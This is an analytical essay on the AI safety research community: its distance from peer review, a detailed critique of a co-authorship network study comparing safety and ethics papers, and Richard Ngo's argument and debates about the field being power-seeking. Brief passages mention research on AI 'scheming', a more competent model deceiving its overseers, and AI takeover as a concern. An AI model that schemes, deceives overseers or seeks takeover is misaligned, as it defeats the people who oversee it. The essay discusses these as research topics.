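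Ford's article in Transformer makes the same complaint, but is fair about why researchers left. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the criticism comes from within the funding network it describes.) The main reason is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years will not want to spend a year on revisions. Forum discussion is quick, detailed and free to read. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape. Overworked academics have used ChatGPT to write their reviews so often that ICML, one of the main conferences, extended its ethics statement to condemn the practice.

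The drawbacks are harder to see from inside the community. Researchers in natural language processing told Ford that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with the venues where others published them. Groupthink is another danger. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the scheming papers. Public trust suffers too, because people tend to trust scientists partly for the slow checks that scientists submit to, and a field without those checks can't count on the same trust.

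Some of what Ford describes has little to do with the community's habits. A former OpenAI employee recalled policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications, and said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. This commercial censorship would also affect a safety researcher who wanted to publish in a journal.

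It is also unclear how much peer review would help. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that do could be as high as 28%. The measure is also harsh, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, although its authors could commission an audit before publishing. Navaie reports no matching figure for machine learning in general, so the pilot can't show that alignment researchers do worse than others in the field. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations seriously. Conference reviewers mostly read a paper without rerunning its experiments, so moving every forum post to a conference would leave most of this lack of independent checking unresolved.

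One reader commented to Ford that most of the critique felt a few years out of date. This reader wrote that training programmes used to recruit among rationalists and effective altruists because most of the interested people were there before ChatGPT, but that they now recruit more widely, for example by advertising on LinkedIn. Another reader objected that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, that MATS sponsors NeurIPS, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants to involve traditional academics, though it could fund only half the projects it wanted to. Both readers sympathise with the field, but other evidence supports their view. Ford reported that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. In December 2025 FAR AI brought more than 300 researchers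 to the *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, held just before NeurIPS so that people could attend both. Together with the rise in safety papers at the main conferences, this evidence makes the claim that safety researchers avoid academic venues much weaker in 2026 than it was when McLean did the interviews.

Closer ties with academics do not bring in the general public. In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also criticized insularity. It argued that a technical community focused on existential risk had sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety and anger into political action.

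## A co-authorship map of 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics

Ahmed and colleagues treated AI ethics as a community parallel to AI safety. Publication records are one way to check how separate the two are, and Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used them to map who writes papers with whom. They concluded that there is a "schism" between the fields, with over 80% of collaborations staying inside one or the other. Their data do show a separation, but it is weaker than "schism" suggests. They did not test whether AI safety is itself a single community.

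### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 people

Dani Roytburg, of Carnegie Mellon University, and Beck Miller, of Emory University, collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of 12 conferences. Four are general AI and machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI), and five focus on natural language processing. The other three are AIES and FAccT, the main ethics conferences, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning.

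To find relevant papers, the researchers drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field. The safety list includes "reward hacking", "jailbreaking" and "interpretability", and the ethics list includes "algorithmic bias", "facial recognition" and "hate speech". The 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword went on to the next stage. In a test on 225 papers sorted by hand, this first filter caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but its false positive rate was 41% for safety and 56% for ethics.

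Roytburg and Miller therefore gave the title and abstract of each surviving paper to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked whether its main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. One agreed with it on 109 and the other on 113, so this second filter seems good enough for the purpose. The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two checkers, but that figure is their raw agreement rate (111 out of 120), whereas kappa should correct for chance agreement.

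The labels come from the keywords. A paper's score is its number of safety matches divided by all its matches, so three safety matches and one ethics match give 0.75. Papers that score 1 are "pure safety", papers that score 0 are "pure ethics", and the rest are "mixed". Authors get a score in the same way, from all their papers together.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
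| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

The main network contains only the 4,564 people in the last row, 22% of all the authors, because Roytburg and Miller found the full network too sparse to analyse. Two people have a tie if they have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations because writing a paper together takes cooperation, whereas a citation is an ambiguous signal. They also built a second network in which two papers have a tie if they share an author.

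### Why the overall figure exceeds both group figures

Homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same group. In the author network it is 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The overall figure can be higher than both group figures because it isn't an average of them.

Take 100 ties between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. If 73.5% of all ties involving safety researchers stay within safety, these 100 are the remaining 26.5%, so there must be about 277 safety–safety ties. The same reasoning for ethics gives about 214 ethics–ethics ties. Each group figure sets its own internal ties against all 100 cross-field ties, but the overall figure counts those 100 only once:

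$$\frac{277}{277+100} = 73.5\% \qquad \frac{214}{214+100} = 68.2\% \qquad \frac{277+214}{277+214+100} = \frac{491}{591} = 83.1\%$$

The paper network's figures look even odder, because the overall figure of 71.2% is higher than both the 46.5% for safety and the 61.6% for ethics. The same arithmetic explains them, and all three are correct. But 73.5% is the relevant figure for how often a safety researcher's collaborations cross into ethics, and it implies that about one in four do.

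These percentages need to be compared with what chance would produce. If two groups are about the same size and people choose co-authors without regard to field, about half of all ties will be within a group. Researchers estimate the chance level with a *null model*, a version of the data with the pattern they are looking for deliberately removed. Roytburg and Miller used two. In one, they kept every tie in place and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of ties but rewired the ties at random. They ran each model 1,000 times, and the observed homophily was higher than either would plausibly produce (p well below 0.01). The observed 83.1% is also far above the chance level of about 51% implied by the tie counts above.

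### What happened to the mixed authors

Just over half of the people in the network, 2,328 of 4,564, are neither pure safety nor pure ethics. Roytburg and Miller nevertheless describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". This can't be right, because a network of exclusive authors would have a homophily of exactly 100%. A pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so the two can't have written a paper together. Every cross-field tie on the map must therefore involve at least one mixed author.

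Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to the nearer field, though they don't state a rule. They give homophily for the full network and again after removing the 100, 200, 300 and 400 best-connected authors, for both authors and papers. In all ten cases the overall figure follows from the two group figures, to within rounding, by the calculation above, which works only if there are two groups and no third. If they did assign mixed authors this way, the 83.1% means that people who lean towards one field mostly write with people who lean the same way, which is still separation but much milder than exclusivity.

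The size of the mixed group is evidence against a schism. Only 9% of people with a single paper are mixed, because one paper gives them little chance to be, but 51% of people with two or more are. As a rough benchmark, if each person's papers were drawn at random from all 6,442, about 59% of people with exactly two papers would be mixed, and more of those with three or four. So researchers do specialise, but about half of those who publish repeatedly have used the vocabulary of both fields. The keywords may exaggerate this overlap, because a fairness paper containing the word "validation" could count as partly about safety.

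Measured homophily is also inflated because the same papers create the ties and determine the labels, so two co-authors are always classified partly on the same evidence. Suppose half of all papers are on safety and half on ethics, everyone writes three papers and picks co-authors without regard to field, and each person takes the label of most of their papers. Two people who write a safety paper together will each get the safety label unless both of their other papers are on ethics, so each has a 3/4 chance of it. The chance that their labels match is then (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%, even though they picked each other at random. Shuffling the labels removes this effect and gives a chance level of 50%, which is too low. The effect is smaller for people with more papers, and it is far too small to explain the observed 83.1%. But the gap between the observed figure and chance is narrower than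 the one calculated from shuffled labels.

### Brokers and distances

Roytburg and Miller also asked who connects the two fields. The shortest path between two researchers is the chain of co-authors that links them in the fewest steps. If Ana and Chloe have each written with Ben but not with each other, the shortest path between them can run through Ben. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1%. (The abstract gives a similar figure for 5% of *papers*, but the corresponding table counts authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a small elite.

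Contact between safety and ethics researchers does depend on a few people, but so would contact between almost any two groups in this network. The top 1% of researchers lie on about 58% of the paths between safety and ethics. When the labels are shuffled at random, they still lie on 52.9%, and the top 5% lie on 86.4%, because prolific authors with many collaborators connect people however the network is divided. Only about five of the 58 percentage points are therefore specific to safety and ethics. In the rewired network, where each person has the same number of ties but with random collaborators, the top 1% lie on 38.3% of the paths. Real collaboration is thus more centralised than random collaboration, but this reflects how AI researchers work in general.

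The claim that these connections are fragile has less support. Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity falls far faster than in the null models, and point out that the share of paths running through the top 1% of authors drops to 0.0% after they remove the 100 best-connected authors. But the share is also 0.0% in both null models, presumably because those 100 people include the whole top 1%. For the top 5%, removing 200 authors cuts the share from 88.1% to 50.8% in the real network, from 86.4% to 47.5% with shuffled labels, and from 77.0% to 18.3% in the rewired network. The drop in the real network is therefore slightly smaller than with shuffled labels and much smaller than in the rewired network. A lower share also means only that the remaining paths depend less on a few people, not that the fields have become disconnected.

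The change in homophily is better evidence for their view. Homophily rises from 83.1% to 90.7% when the 400 best-connected authors are removed, so those authors do have more than their share of cross-field ties. Part of this is again automatic, because a person with 20 papers has far more chances than a person with two to match a keyword from the other list.

Their last measure is how many pairs of authors a short chain of co-authors can connect:

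| Steps | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Cross-field pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise the middle row, where chains of up to five steps link 16.9% of cross-field pairs, against 21.5% expected by chance. But chains of that length link even fewer pairs of ethics researchers (15.0%). At five steps, a typical ethics researcher is therefore closer to people in safety than to other ethics researchers, the opposite of what we would expect if the fields were walled off from each other. The cross-field figure is below the average of the two within-field figures (19.3%) mainly because safety researchers are so well connected to one another. By seven steps, the difference between the cross-field figure and the within-field average is no longer statistically significant.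 Cross-field pairs are clearly the hardest to connect only at three steps, which fits the idea that the two groups have different immediate colleagues but belong to the same wider profession.

The 21.5% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. With random labels, a cross-field pair is an average pair, and the three figures in the middle row average about 18.5% if the groups are roughly equal in size. The average would reach 21.5% only if more than four-fifths of the authors were in safety. The shuffle probably inflated the figure by also giving safety and ethics labels to the mixed authors, who have more papers and so are easier to reach. If so, the true shortfall is closer to two percentage points than to five.

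The map's omissions, by contrast, probably make the gap look narrower than it is. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, because nobody has reviewed them and the many that later appear at a conference would be counted twice. They also left out journals, technical reports from AI companies and forum posts. The people whom Ahmed and colleagues studied often publish in those places, and it seems unlikely that many of them write with fairness researchers. Legal scholars and philosophers who work on AI ethics tend to publish in journals, and they probably don't often write with alignment researchers.

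### How often the two fields discuss each other

Two groups can work separately and still follow each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the text, rather than the authorship, of 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT and 1,780 safety papers. Unlike Roytburg and Miller's study, it included preprints from 35 safety labs and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the concerns of both.

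They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the ethics papers, 75% never referred to safety, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics. Only 32 papers, under 1%, attacked the other field's outlook. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to do so, for example by arguing that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Another 59 papers seriously tried to join the two fields. The public argument over whether existential risk distracts from present harms hardly appears in the research literature, so "schism" overstates the quarrel there.

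Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, which is stronger than anything they measured. Someone who proves a theorem about robustness to noisy data would count as disengaged, despite having no particular reason to discuss discrimination. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, agreement was only moderate at first (a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining concerns). It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgements, so the final figures are not fully independent of the model.

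They also found that the fields share many problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and the question of whose values an AI system should learn. The fields meet most directly on this last question. Methods for moral reasoning and methods for learning what people value each appear in roughly a third of the papers that engage closely with the other field, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged papers. Technical work almost never connects the two fields. About 20% of the disengaged papers deal with adversarial robustness, but none of the 59 bridging papers do.

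This overlap gives some support to the remedies that Roytburg and Miller propose. They want benchmarks that test both whether a model resists jailbreaks and whether it treats groups fairly, and conference tracks that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. They also want the two fields to borrow more of each other's methods, such as using interpretability tools to audit systems for bias. Separate venues probably explain part of the gap. AIES and FAccT supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers on the map, and safety has no conference of its own on that scale.

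### Whether safety itself forms one cluster

Even a perfect measurement of the distance between safety and ethics would not show whether safety is a single community. Physicists rarely write papers with historians, yet those who study galaxies may never meet those who study superconductors. High homophily for safety is likewise compatible with one tight group or a dozen separate ones. Roytburg and Miller gave all safety papers the same label before they drew the network, so they could not have found divisions within safety. Their table gives some reason to suspect divisions, because 60% of safety–safety pairs remain unlinked even after seven steps, although safety authors are better connected than ethics authors. Some of those pairs may be linked through papers on other subjects, which the map leaves out.

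There are reasons to expect divisions within AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers and found four clusters of terms that appeared together in titles and abstracts: human and social concerns such as trust and accountability, safe reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and error while avoiding dangerous mistakes), the reliability of ordinary classifiers, and adversarial attacks. The most common risk in these papers was noisy or unusual data, and only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. They argue that safety is much broader than its reputation. This breadth partly reflects their search, which accepted any AI paper with a word beginning with "robust" before they screened the results by hand. The search also ended in November 2023, before the recent boom, and left out forums and most preprints,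 where existential risk comes up more. The clusters also group terms rather than researchers, and one person can write about both attacks and classifiers.

Researchers who use the same word may also want different things. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three aims that are all called alignment: getting a system to do its task reliably, keeping deployed systems from worsening social problems, and preventing a takeover by AI. These aims can conflict. Someone with the first aim will want a model to make fewer factual errors, while someone with the third may worry that a more competent model is better at deceiving its overseers. Roytburg and Miller count two of the three as safety, so their map would not show a dispute between researchers who hold those two.

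A direct test would draw the co-authorship network from safety papers alone, with no labels, and use an algorithm to look for clusters, meaning sets of people with more ties to one another than their overall number of ties would predict. If safety is one community, the clusters should be weak, with many ties between them. If it is several, the clusters should be sharp and should match something outside the network, such as research topic, employer or funder. The outside match matters because clustering algorithms find clusters in nearly everything. *Constructing the Field of Philanthropic and Nonprofit Studies* (2026) applied this kind of algorithm to the citations among 60,917 articles in a field with no such controversy. About 30% of the articles had no links to the rest, and the others split into 20 clusters, from social movements to gift-giving. A dozen clusters in AI safety would therefore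 be little evidence that it is several communities, unless a comparable field had far fewer.

Choosing which papers to include would be the hard part. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as safety research and is now standard practice. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a database of the field's history, lists 25 preprints on the method from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Including them all would add many engineers with no other connection to safety, but leaving them out would drop some of the field's most successful work.

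The closest existing attempt at such a map is *What Holds AI Safety Together*, a LessWrong post by social science PhD students. They hand-picked 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and mapped the 1,815 authors, giving less weight to ties from papers with many authors. Over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network, though academics and company researchers form distinct clusters within it. Fewer than 10% of the authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often connect others. Most of these multi-affiliation authors had moved between sectors in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central than the elite universities, because their staff wrote more with one another. The students interpret AI safety less as a unified field than as a "trading zone", where institutions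 exchange knowledge, money and computing power while staying independent.

The clusters are more informative than the 95%. The students built their list partly from prominent figures' reading lists and searches of prominent researchers' work, and papers found that way are likely to share authors. Commenters objected that 200 papers is too few. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and that fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions, which might help explain why universities look so central. The students agreed that this was possible. They plan to try a larger list and add a comparison field, possibly AI capabilities or another area of computer science, to find out whether safety's structure is unusual.

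## Richard Ngo's argument that the AI safety community is structurally power-seeking

Richard Ngo argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (July 2024) that the AI safety community tends to increase its own power, that it does so more than most other advocacy groups, and that outsiders will predictably resist. Ngo, then an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, meant the post as constructive criticism of a community he belonged to. Much of its useful content came out in his arguments with people who replied.

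### The 2024 post

Ngo calls a group structurally power-seeking if it "tends to take actions which significantly increase its power". He leaves motives out of the definition because outsiders can't check them. Someone who wants influence over AI to prevent a disaster and someone who simply wants influence may take the same job and give the same reason for it. Ngo says the label doesn't imply that anyone is selfish or that any strategy is mistaken, since doing the right thing often requires some power.

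Ngo gives six examples of power-seeking. People in the field try to raise a lot of money, gain influence inside governments and companies, and control how AI systems acquire their values. When hiring and awarding grants, they favour people who worry about AI risk. They try to prevent the release of some information, including research results and model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model). They also recruit high school and college students.

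Ngo admits that nobody gets anything done without seeking some power, but thinks AI safety does more of it than most advocacy groups, for three reasons. First, its members are unusually consequentialist. They judge actions by their results, and people who reason backwards from a desired result usually find that power would help. Second, they feel unusual urgency, because many of them expect the rest of the world to act too late and conclude that somebody needs a central plan. Third, the field concentrates on elites with similar motivations, partly because it is young, partly because the risks are abstract, and partly because its founders set the pattern.

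Ngo's second claim is that the world has strong defences against groups that gather power. He lists the backlash so far: criticism of companies that do not release their models, criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism, AI ethics researchers asking "whose values" AI will follow, and an accelerationist movement built around open-source AI. These defences often operate even when the group's arguments are good. For example, if safety researchers propose a licence for training large models, an opponent can ask who will sit on the licensing board instead of refuting their account of the danger. Ngo thinks this kind of response is sensible because people often invent arguments to justify getting what they want.

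His third claim is that strategies that depend on power will become more of a gamble. People who took advanced AI seriously early on can gain a great deal if it keeps growing in importance, and safety advocates had already helped to found three leading AI companies. But as more people realise that control over AI is valuable, people who are extremely good at power struggles will join in, and safety researchers may not be among them.

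Ngo therefore recommends more work on legitimacy, such as informing the public and designing mechanisms to stop anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He also recommends caring less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI risk and more about whether they are broadly competent, since competent people will come to see the danger as it becomes less speculative. In a later addition, he warns against believing it is one's job to "ensure" that things go well. Someone who believes this, he argues, will see unreasonable people as threats to the plan and try to control them, then worry more and try to control more when that backfires.

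Some readers took Ngo's argument as advice to seek power more tactfully. One of them imagined Alice, who is accused of power-seeking when she goes to a networking event hoping for a job in housing policy. Ngo replied that going to one event is obviously not power-seeking, just as one grain of sand is not a heap, but that pitching oneself to every powerful person one can reach obviously is. He also rejected the idea that a movement can avoid the backlash by seeking power more cleverly. His recommendations are ways to pursue a goal with *less* power. Prioritising competence means trying less hard to get one's own candidate appointed, and prioritising legitimacy makes it harder to carry out one's own ideas when others disagree.

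That is a real drawback, and Joe Collman, one of the commenters, did not think the field could accept it. He expected that success would require people with a rare combination of views and abilities in positions of power, with constraints on how they used it. Ngo answered that a cognitive bias tends to make people who expect doom overrate strategies that require power. Collman replied that his own biases pushed him the other way. They could not settle this without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

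### Is there one community to accuse?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety objected that people interested in AI safety are too diverse to count as a community. His examples were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies technology and work, and Dawn Song, a computer security researcher. Hendrycks thought Ngo's charge would be more accurate if it were limited to the San Francisco Bay Area alignment community. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, found even that too broad. He said Lightcone and MIRI were very separate from Open Philanthropy and from Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley.

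Ngo compared people who deny that AI safety is a single power base to a Protestant who insists that Episcopalians and Baptists don't belong in the same category. The differences look much larger to insiders than to everybody else. When Habryka pointed out that Open Philanthropy would not fund Lightcone, Ngo imagined an Episcopalian telling a Muslim or atheist neighbour that the two churches have no shared power base because they argue about theology and one donor supports only the Baptists. The neighbour would not be convinced, since the churches' members socialise, visit each other's churches and campaign for many of the same laws. Ngo argued that every faction contains smaller factions, so under a strict enough standard nothing would count as a power base. People still usefully talk about "the US government" despite the hatred between its parties, and about "big tech" despite the competition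 between its companies.

Another commenter, who knew more about churches, thought conservative Anglicans and Baptists were a bad pair for Ngo to pick. The two groups worship very differently and are funded by separate congregations. Anglican churches are hierarchical, while a Baptist congregation can vote to remove its own pastor. The groups do campaign together against abortion and gay marriage. The commenter was inclined to call them distinct power bases within a broader conservative Christian world, which is fairly close to Habryka's description of AI safety.

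Ngo proposed judging whether the groups share a power base by how fiercely they fight among themselves and how many policies they have in common, rather than by exchanging analogies.

On the first, Habryka said that some parts of the field were trying to eradicate others. Ngo called this "massive hyperbole". He would accept the description for the fights among AI ethics researchers, AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who use legal measures and attacks in major newspapers, but he had heard of nothing so harsh within AI safety. Habryka replied that he considered most of the EA-linked alignment world's work harmful, had called for various people to be fired, had urged others to reconsider their relationship with EA, and had taken steps to get the EA community to shut down. The conflict was harsher than Ngo had assumed, though mostly private. At least one reader who had grouped Lightcone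 with the rest became less willing to do so.

On the second test, Ngo said that when it matters, these groups band together behind interpretability research, AI legislation, and efforts to convince the public and policymakers that the risk is serious. This is a weaker test than it seems, because groups can support the same policy without being one power base. In the American South, for example, Baptists and bootleggers both favoured laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The answer also depends on how broadly a policy is described. Almost everyone in AI safety wants "AI legislation", but in 2026 they split over a specific bill that would have limited what states could do.

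Neither test has a threshold, and Ngo applied them loosely. Habryka assumed they could at least agree to leave OpenAI out. Ngo was not sure, since OpenAI had once been the most prominent group talking about AI risk, and people who cared about safety had done some of its best work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He thought this would look to an outsider like two groups that had built a shared power base and then failed to keep it from splitting.

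A remark by Habryka suggests that a better test is whether one group gains power when another does. He said he was not competing with the EA-linked organisations he opposed, and tended to gain power as they did. If that is generally true, the groups share something important even if they dislike each other. It would also explain why an outsider who worries about AI safety's influence may not care which faction holds it. But the test would include people who benefit from the field's growth without having any say in what it does, which probably describes most of the academics Hendrycks had in mind.

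In a later comment about who should count as a leader of AI safety, Ngo drew finer distinctions, listing five clusters outside the EA-linked mainstream: MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and a loose group, including himself, that studies social and political dynamics. He described the Anthropic cluster as more favourable to racing ahead than the mainstream is, while PauseAI wants to stop the race, so the two have very little in common by his second test.

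### More power-seeking than whom?

Because the definition ignores motives, it covers any effective charity. A malaria charity or a hospital also raises money, lobbies health ministries, hires people who care about its work and recruits on campuses. Ngo concedes this, so his first claim depends almost entirely on the comparison with "most other advocacy groups". Without that comparison, the claim is only that AI safety is an organised cause.

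Ngo did not measure whether the AI safety community seeks more power than most other groups. One commenter asked whether he was sure that the Sierra Club, the Fabian Society or the Anti-Defamation League seek less, and said that such claims rest mostly on "vibes". Ngo replied that he had written "most" groups rather than "any", and that asking him to be sure was an isolated demand for rigour, meaning a standard of proof that people apply only to claims they dislike. He said he had used his three reasons to deal with the difficulty of comparing movements, and he added a fourth, the field's rapid growth.

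These reasons make the claim plausible, but each could also fail to produce power-seeking. The commenter pointed out that consequentialism can reduce the appetite for power when the goal is limited. Someone who wants to maximise the good in the world can always use more resources, whereas someone who wants to design a safe system would like to do it with as few as possible. Environmentalists also have urgent deadlines and elite clubs, and their movement has been about political control from the start.

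The commenter also noted that environmentalists spent more than $30 million on lobbying in 2023, compared with around $2 million for AI safety, and that they have political parties in 90 countries and are in government in five. But these figures compare the size of the two movements, while Ngo's claim is about how they tend to behave. Perhaps 700 people worked full-time on AI safety around then, so its lobbying spending was a little under $3,000 per person. Environmental groups would match that rate with about 10,000 employees, and they have far more, so they spend less per person. The calculation is crude, partly because the staff are spread around the world and the lobbying is mostly American, but it shows that measuring spending per person instead of in total can easily reverse the comparison.

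A fair study would choose the comparison groups in advance and match them for age and size, since a movement with ministers in government no longer needs to behave like a young one. It could then measure several things:

- **Effort.** What share of money and staff time goes into lobbying, elections, recruitment and placing people in influential jobs, as opposed to research or services?
- **Hiring.** How often does a job that involves no advocacy require agreement with the cause? Nobody is surprised that Greenpeace's campaigners are environmentalists, but it would be more telling if its accountants had to be.
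- **Discretion.** Do the policies a group supports leave later decisions to its own members? A ban on leaded petrol gives environmentalists nothing further to decide, whereas a licensing board with environmentalists on it does.
- **Accountability.** Can paying members vote out the leaders, or do the leaders answer mainly to a few donors?

AI safety would probably look unusual on accountability, since it has few mass-membership organisations and depends heavily on one grant-maker. It might also look unusual on hiring. It is much harder to guess how it would compare on effort, because so much of the field's money pays for technical research.

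### The author's employer

The original version of the post did not mention that Ngo worked at OpenAI. One reader asked for a disclaimer, mainly for the sake of newcomers. Another found the omission glaring, arguing that OpenAI was trying to acquire far more power than any group in history and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues. A third suggested that OpenAI would probably benefit if the safety community had little influence. None of them accused Ngo of writing on the company's behalf, and one said that a tobacco company employee can give anti-smoking campaigners good advice but should disclose where they work.

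Ngo added the disclaimer and a paragraph saying that big companies, especially AI companies, are strongly power-seeking too. He had left the companies out because he thought everybody already knew this. He accepted one reason for disclosure, that employees filter out ideas that could get them into trouble, sometimes without noticing. His later writing supports this. In *What just happened?* (2026), a series of posts on what went wrong in alignment research, he describes rereading a post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and finding that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he feared the community would alienate OpenAI.

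Ngo's job doesn't make his argument false, but it draws attention to a gap in his advice, which doesn't account for power over AI being partly relative. If safety advocates hold back and the companies they want to restrain do not, the companies' share of that power grows. Ngo would presumably reply that advocates who grab for power lose it anyway when the backlash comes. His case therefore depends on how much of the backlash their own behaviour causes.

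### Asking a government to act

Commenters also argued about MIRI. One accused it of having planned to get hold of a godlike AI and take over the world, which others called grossly inaccurate. MIRI had once hoped to build a benevolent superintelligence itself, but by about 2016 it was thinking about a more limited system that would do just enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Its stock example, which it did not mean as a real plan, was an AI that melts the world's advanced computer chips. A commenter said that a private group that did this would have to start with something like terrorism and might soon be fighting its own government.

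Habryka answered that it matters who would prevent dangerous AI, and that asking the US government to do it gives the person asking no meaningful power. In his view, MIRI was designing an institution for others to run, not trying to put itself in charge.

Ngo thought this debate missed his point. People who want power for good ends find it very hard to prove their intentions, so the defences apply to them anyway. He had already argued that most proposals for AI regulation are structurally power-seeking, because they would let safety researchers decide, officially or in practice, which models are allowed.

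That is true of some proposals but not others. If a law makes AI companies pay for the damage their models cause, the decisions go to courts, which are independent of the field. If a law requires outside experts to approve each model, most of the qualified experts today come from a small circle of safety organisations, and they would gain authority and income. Habryka is right that asking for regulation is different from holding power, but a critic can reasonably ask who would fill the new posts. The same question applies to the alternative, in which the companies' own employees decide.

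### How much of the backlash was avoidable?

Ngo's main example of a backlash was effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. He argued in 2024 that the safety community's attacks on open-source AI had helped turn e/acc from a group of anonymous Twitter accounts into an organised political force, and that this might lead to a Trump White House strongly opposed to AI regulation. He had seen e/acc supporters adapt a libertarian flag to dare people to come and take their computer chips. SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, had also pushed serious libertarians he knew in the same direction.

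A commenter called Akash replied that people who want maximum speed would have clashed with people who fear it, whatever anyone said about open source. Asked for more evidence, Ngo said he couldn't think of any that others could easily check, and that he relied on impressions from knowing people on both sides. His prediction has held up well, given the Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in 2026, but that doesn't show he had the cause right. Opponents also had a simpler motive, which is that regulation costs money. As another commenter said of environmentalism, people who have to pay new costs will fight back.

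Ngo advised writing proposals that leave about a fifth of the problem unaddressed, because trying to cover every scenario provokes disproportionate resistance. For instance, he said that someone who mainly fears AI built by large companies and governments should basically ignore open source. One reader objected that this treats open source as the work of small groups of hackers, when Meta was the largest supplier of open models at the time.

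In LessWrong's annual review of older posts, a reader accepted the factual claims in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* but gave it a score of zero. The reader thought Ngo had overestimated how much the field could do about these problems, arguing that Americans have sorted themselves so thoroughly into two political camps that any issue becomes polarised once enough voters notice it, unless the country changes its electoral system. In the reader's view, safety advocates need public attention to pass major laws, but that attention brings polarisation, and greater modesty would not remove this trade-off.

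This is a good objection to Ngo's advice, but it explains only part of the backlash. Complaints from AI ethics researchers about whose values AI will follow have little to do with the two-party system, and the objection does not explain which party turned against AI safety or how bitterly. Comparing similar bills from different sponsors could help identify the cause. If power-seeking provokes people, a bill backed by EA-funded groups should meet more hostility than a nearly identical one backed by trade unions or parents' organisations. If the cause is cost or party loyalty, the sponsor should make little difference.

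### From power-seeking to accountability

In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, a talk from a 2024 EA conference in Boston, Ngo (2025) shifted his focus from how outsiders see the field to the damage it could do. He said that EA and AI safety had first focused on ideas, then built organisations, and now affected the world at a scale where good intentions were not enough. He blamed environmentalism for causing climate change by blocking nuclear power, a claim he later called an overstatement. He warned that safety advocates might similarly slow down interpretability research by restricting open models, or make an AI takeover easier by centralising control over AI.

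In the talk, Ngo also gave more specific advice about legitimacy. He said that the more important AI becomes, the more its regulation should resemble a constitution, with checks and balances that both sides can trust, and that an agency with the power to veto AI models is not enough. He compared safety researchers to first responders, who are essential but make a mess if they try to do the whole job themselves. A LessWrong commenter, Noosphere89, disagreed, arguing that human survival might require uncooperative measures such as restricting open source, and that effective altruists should therefore be ready to win power struggles.

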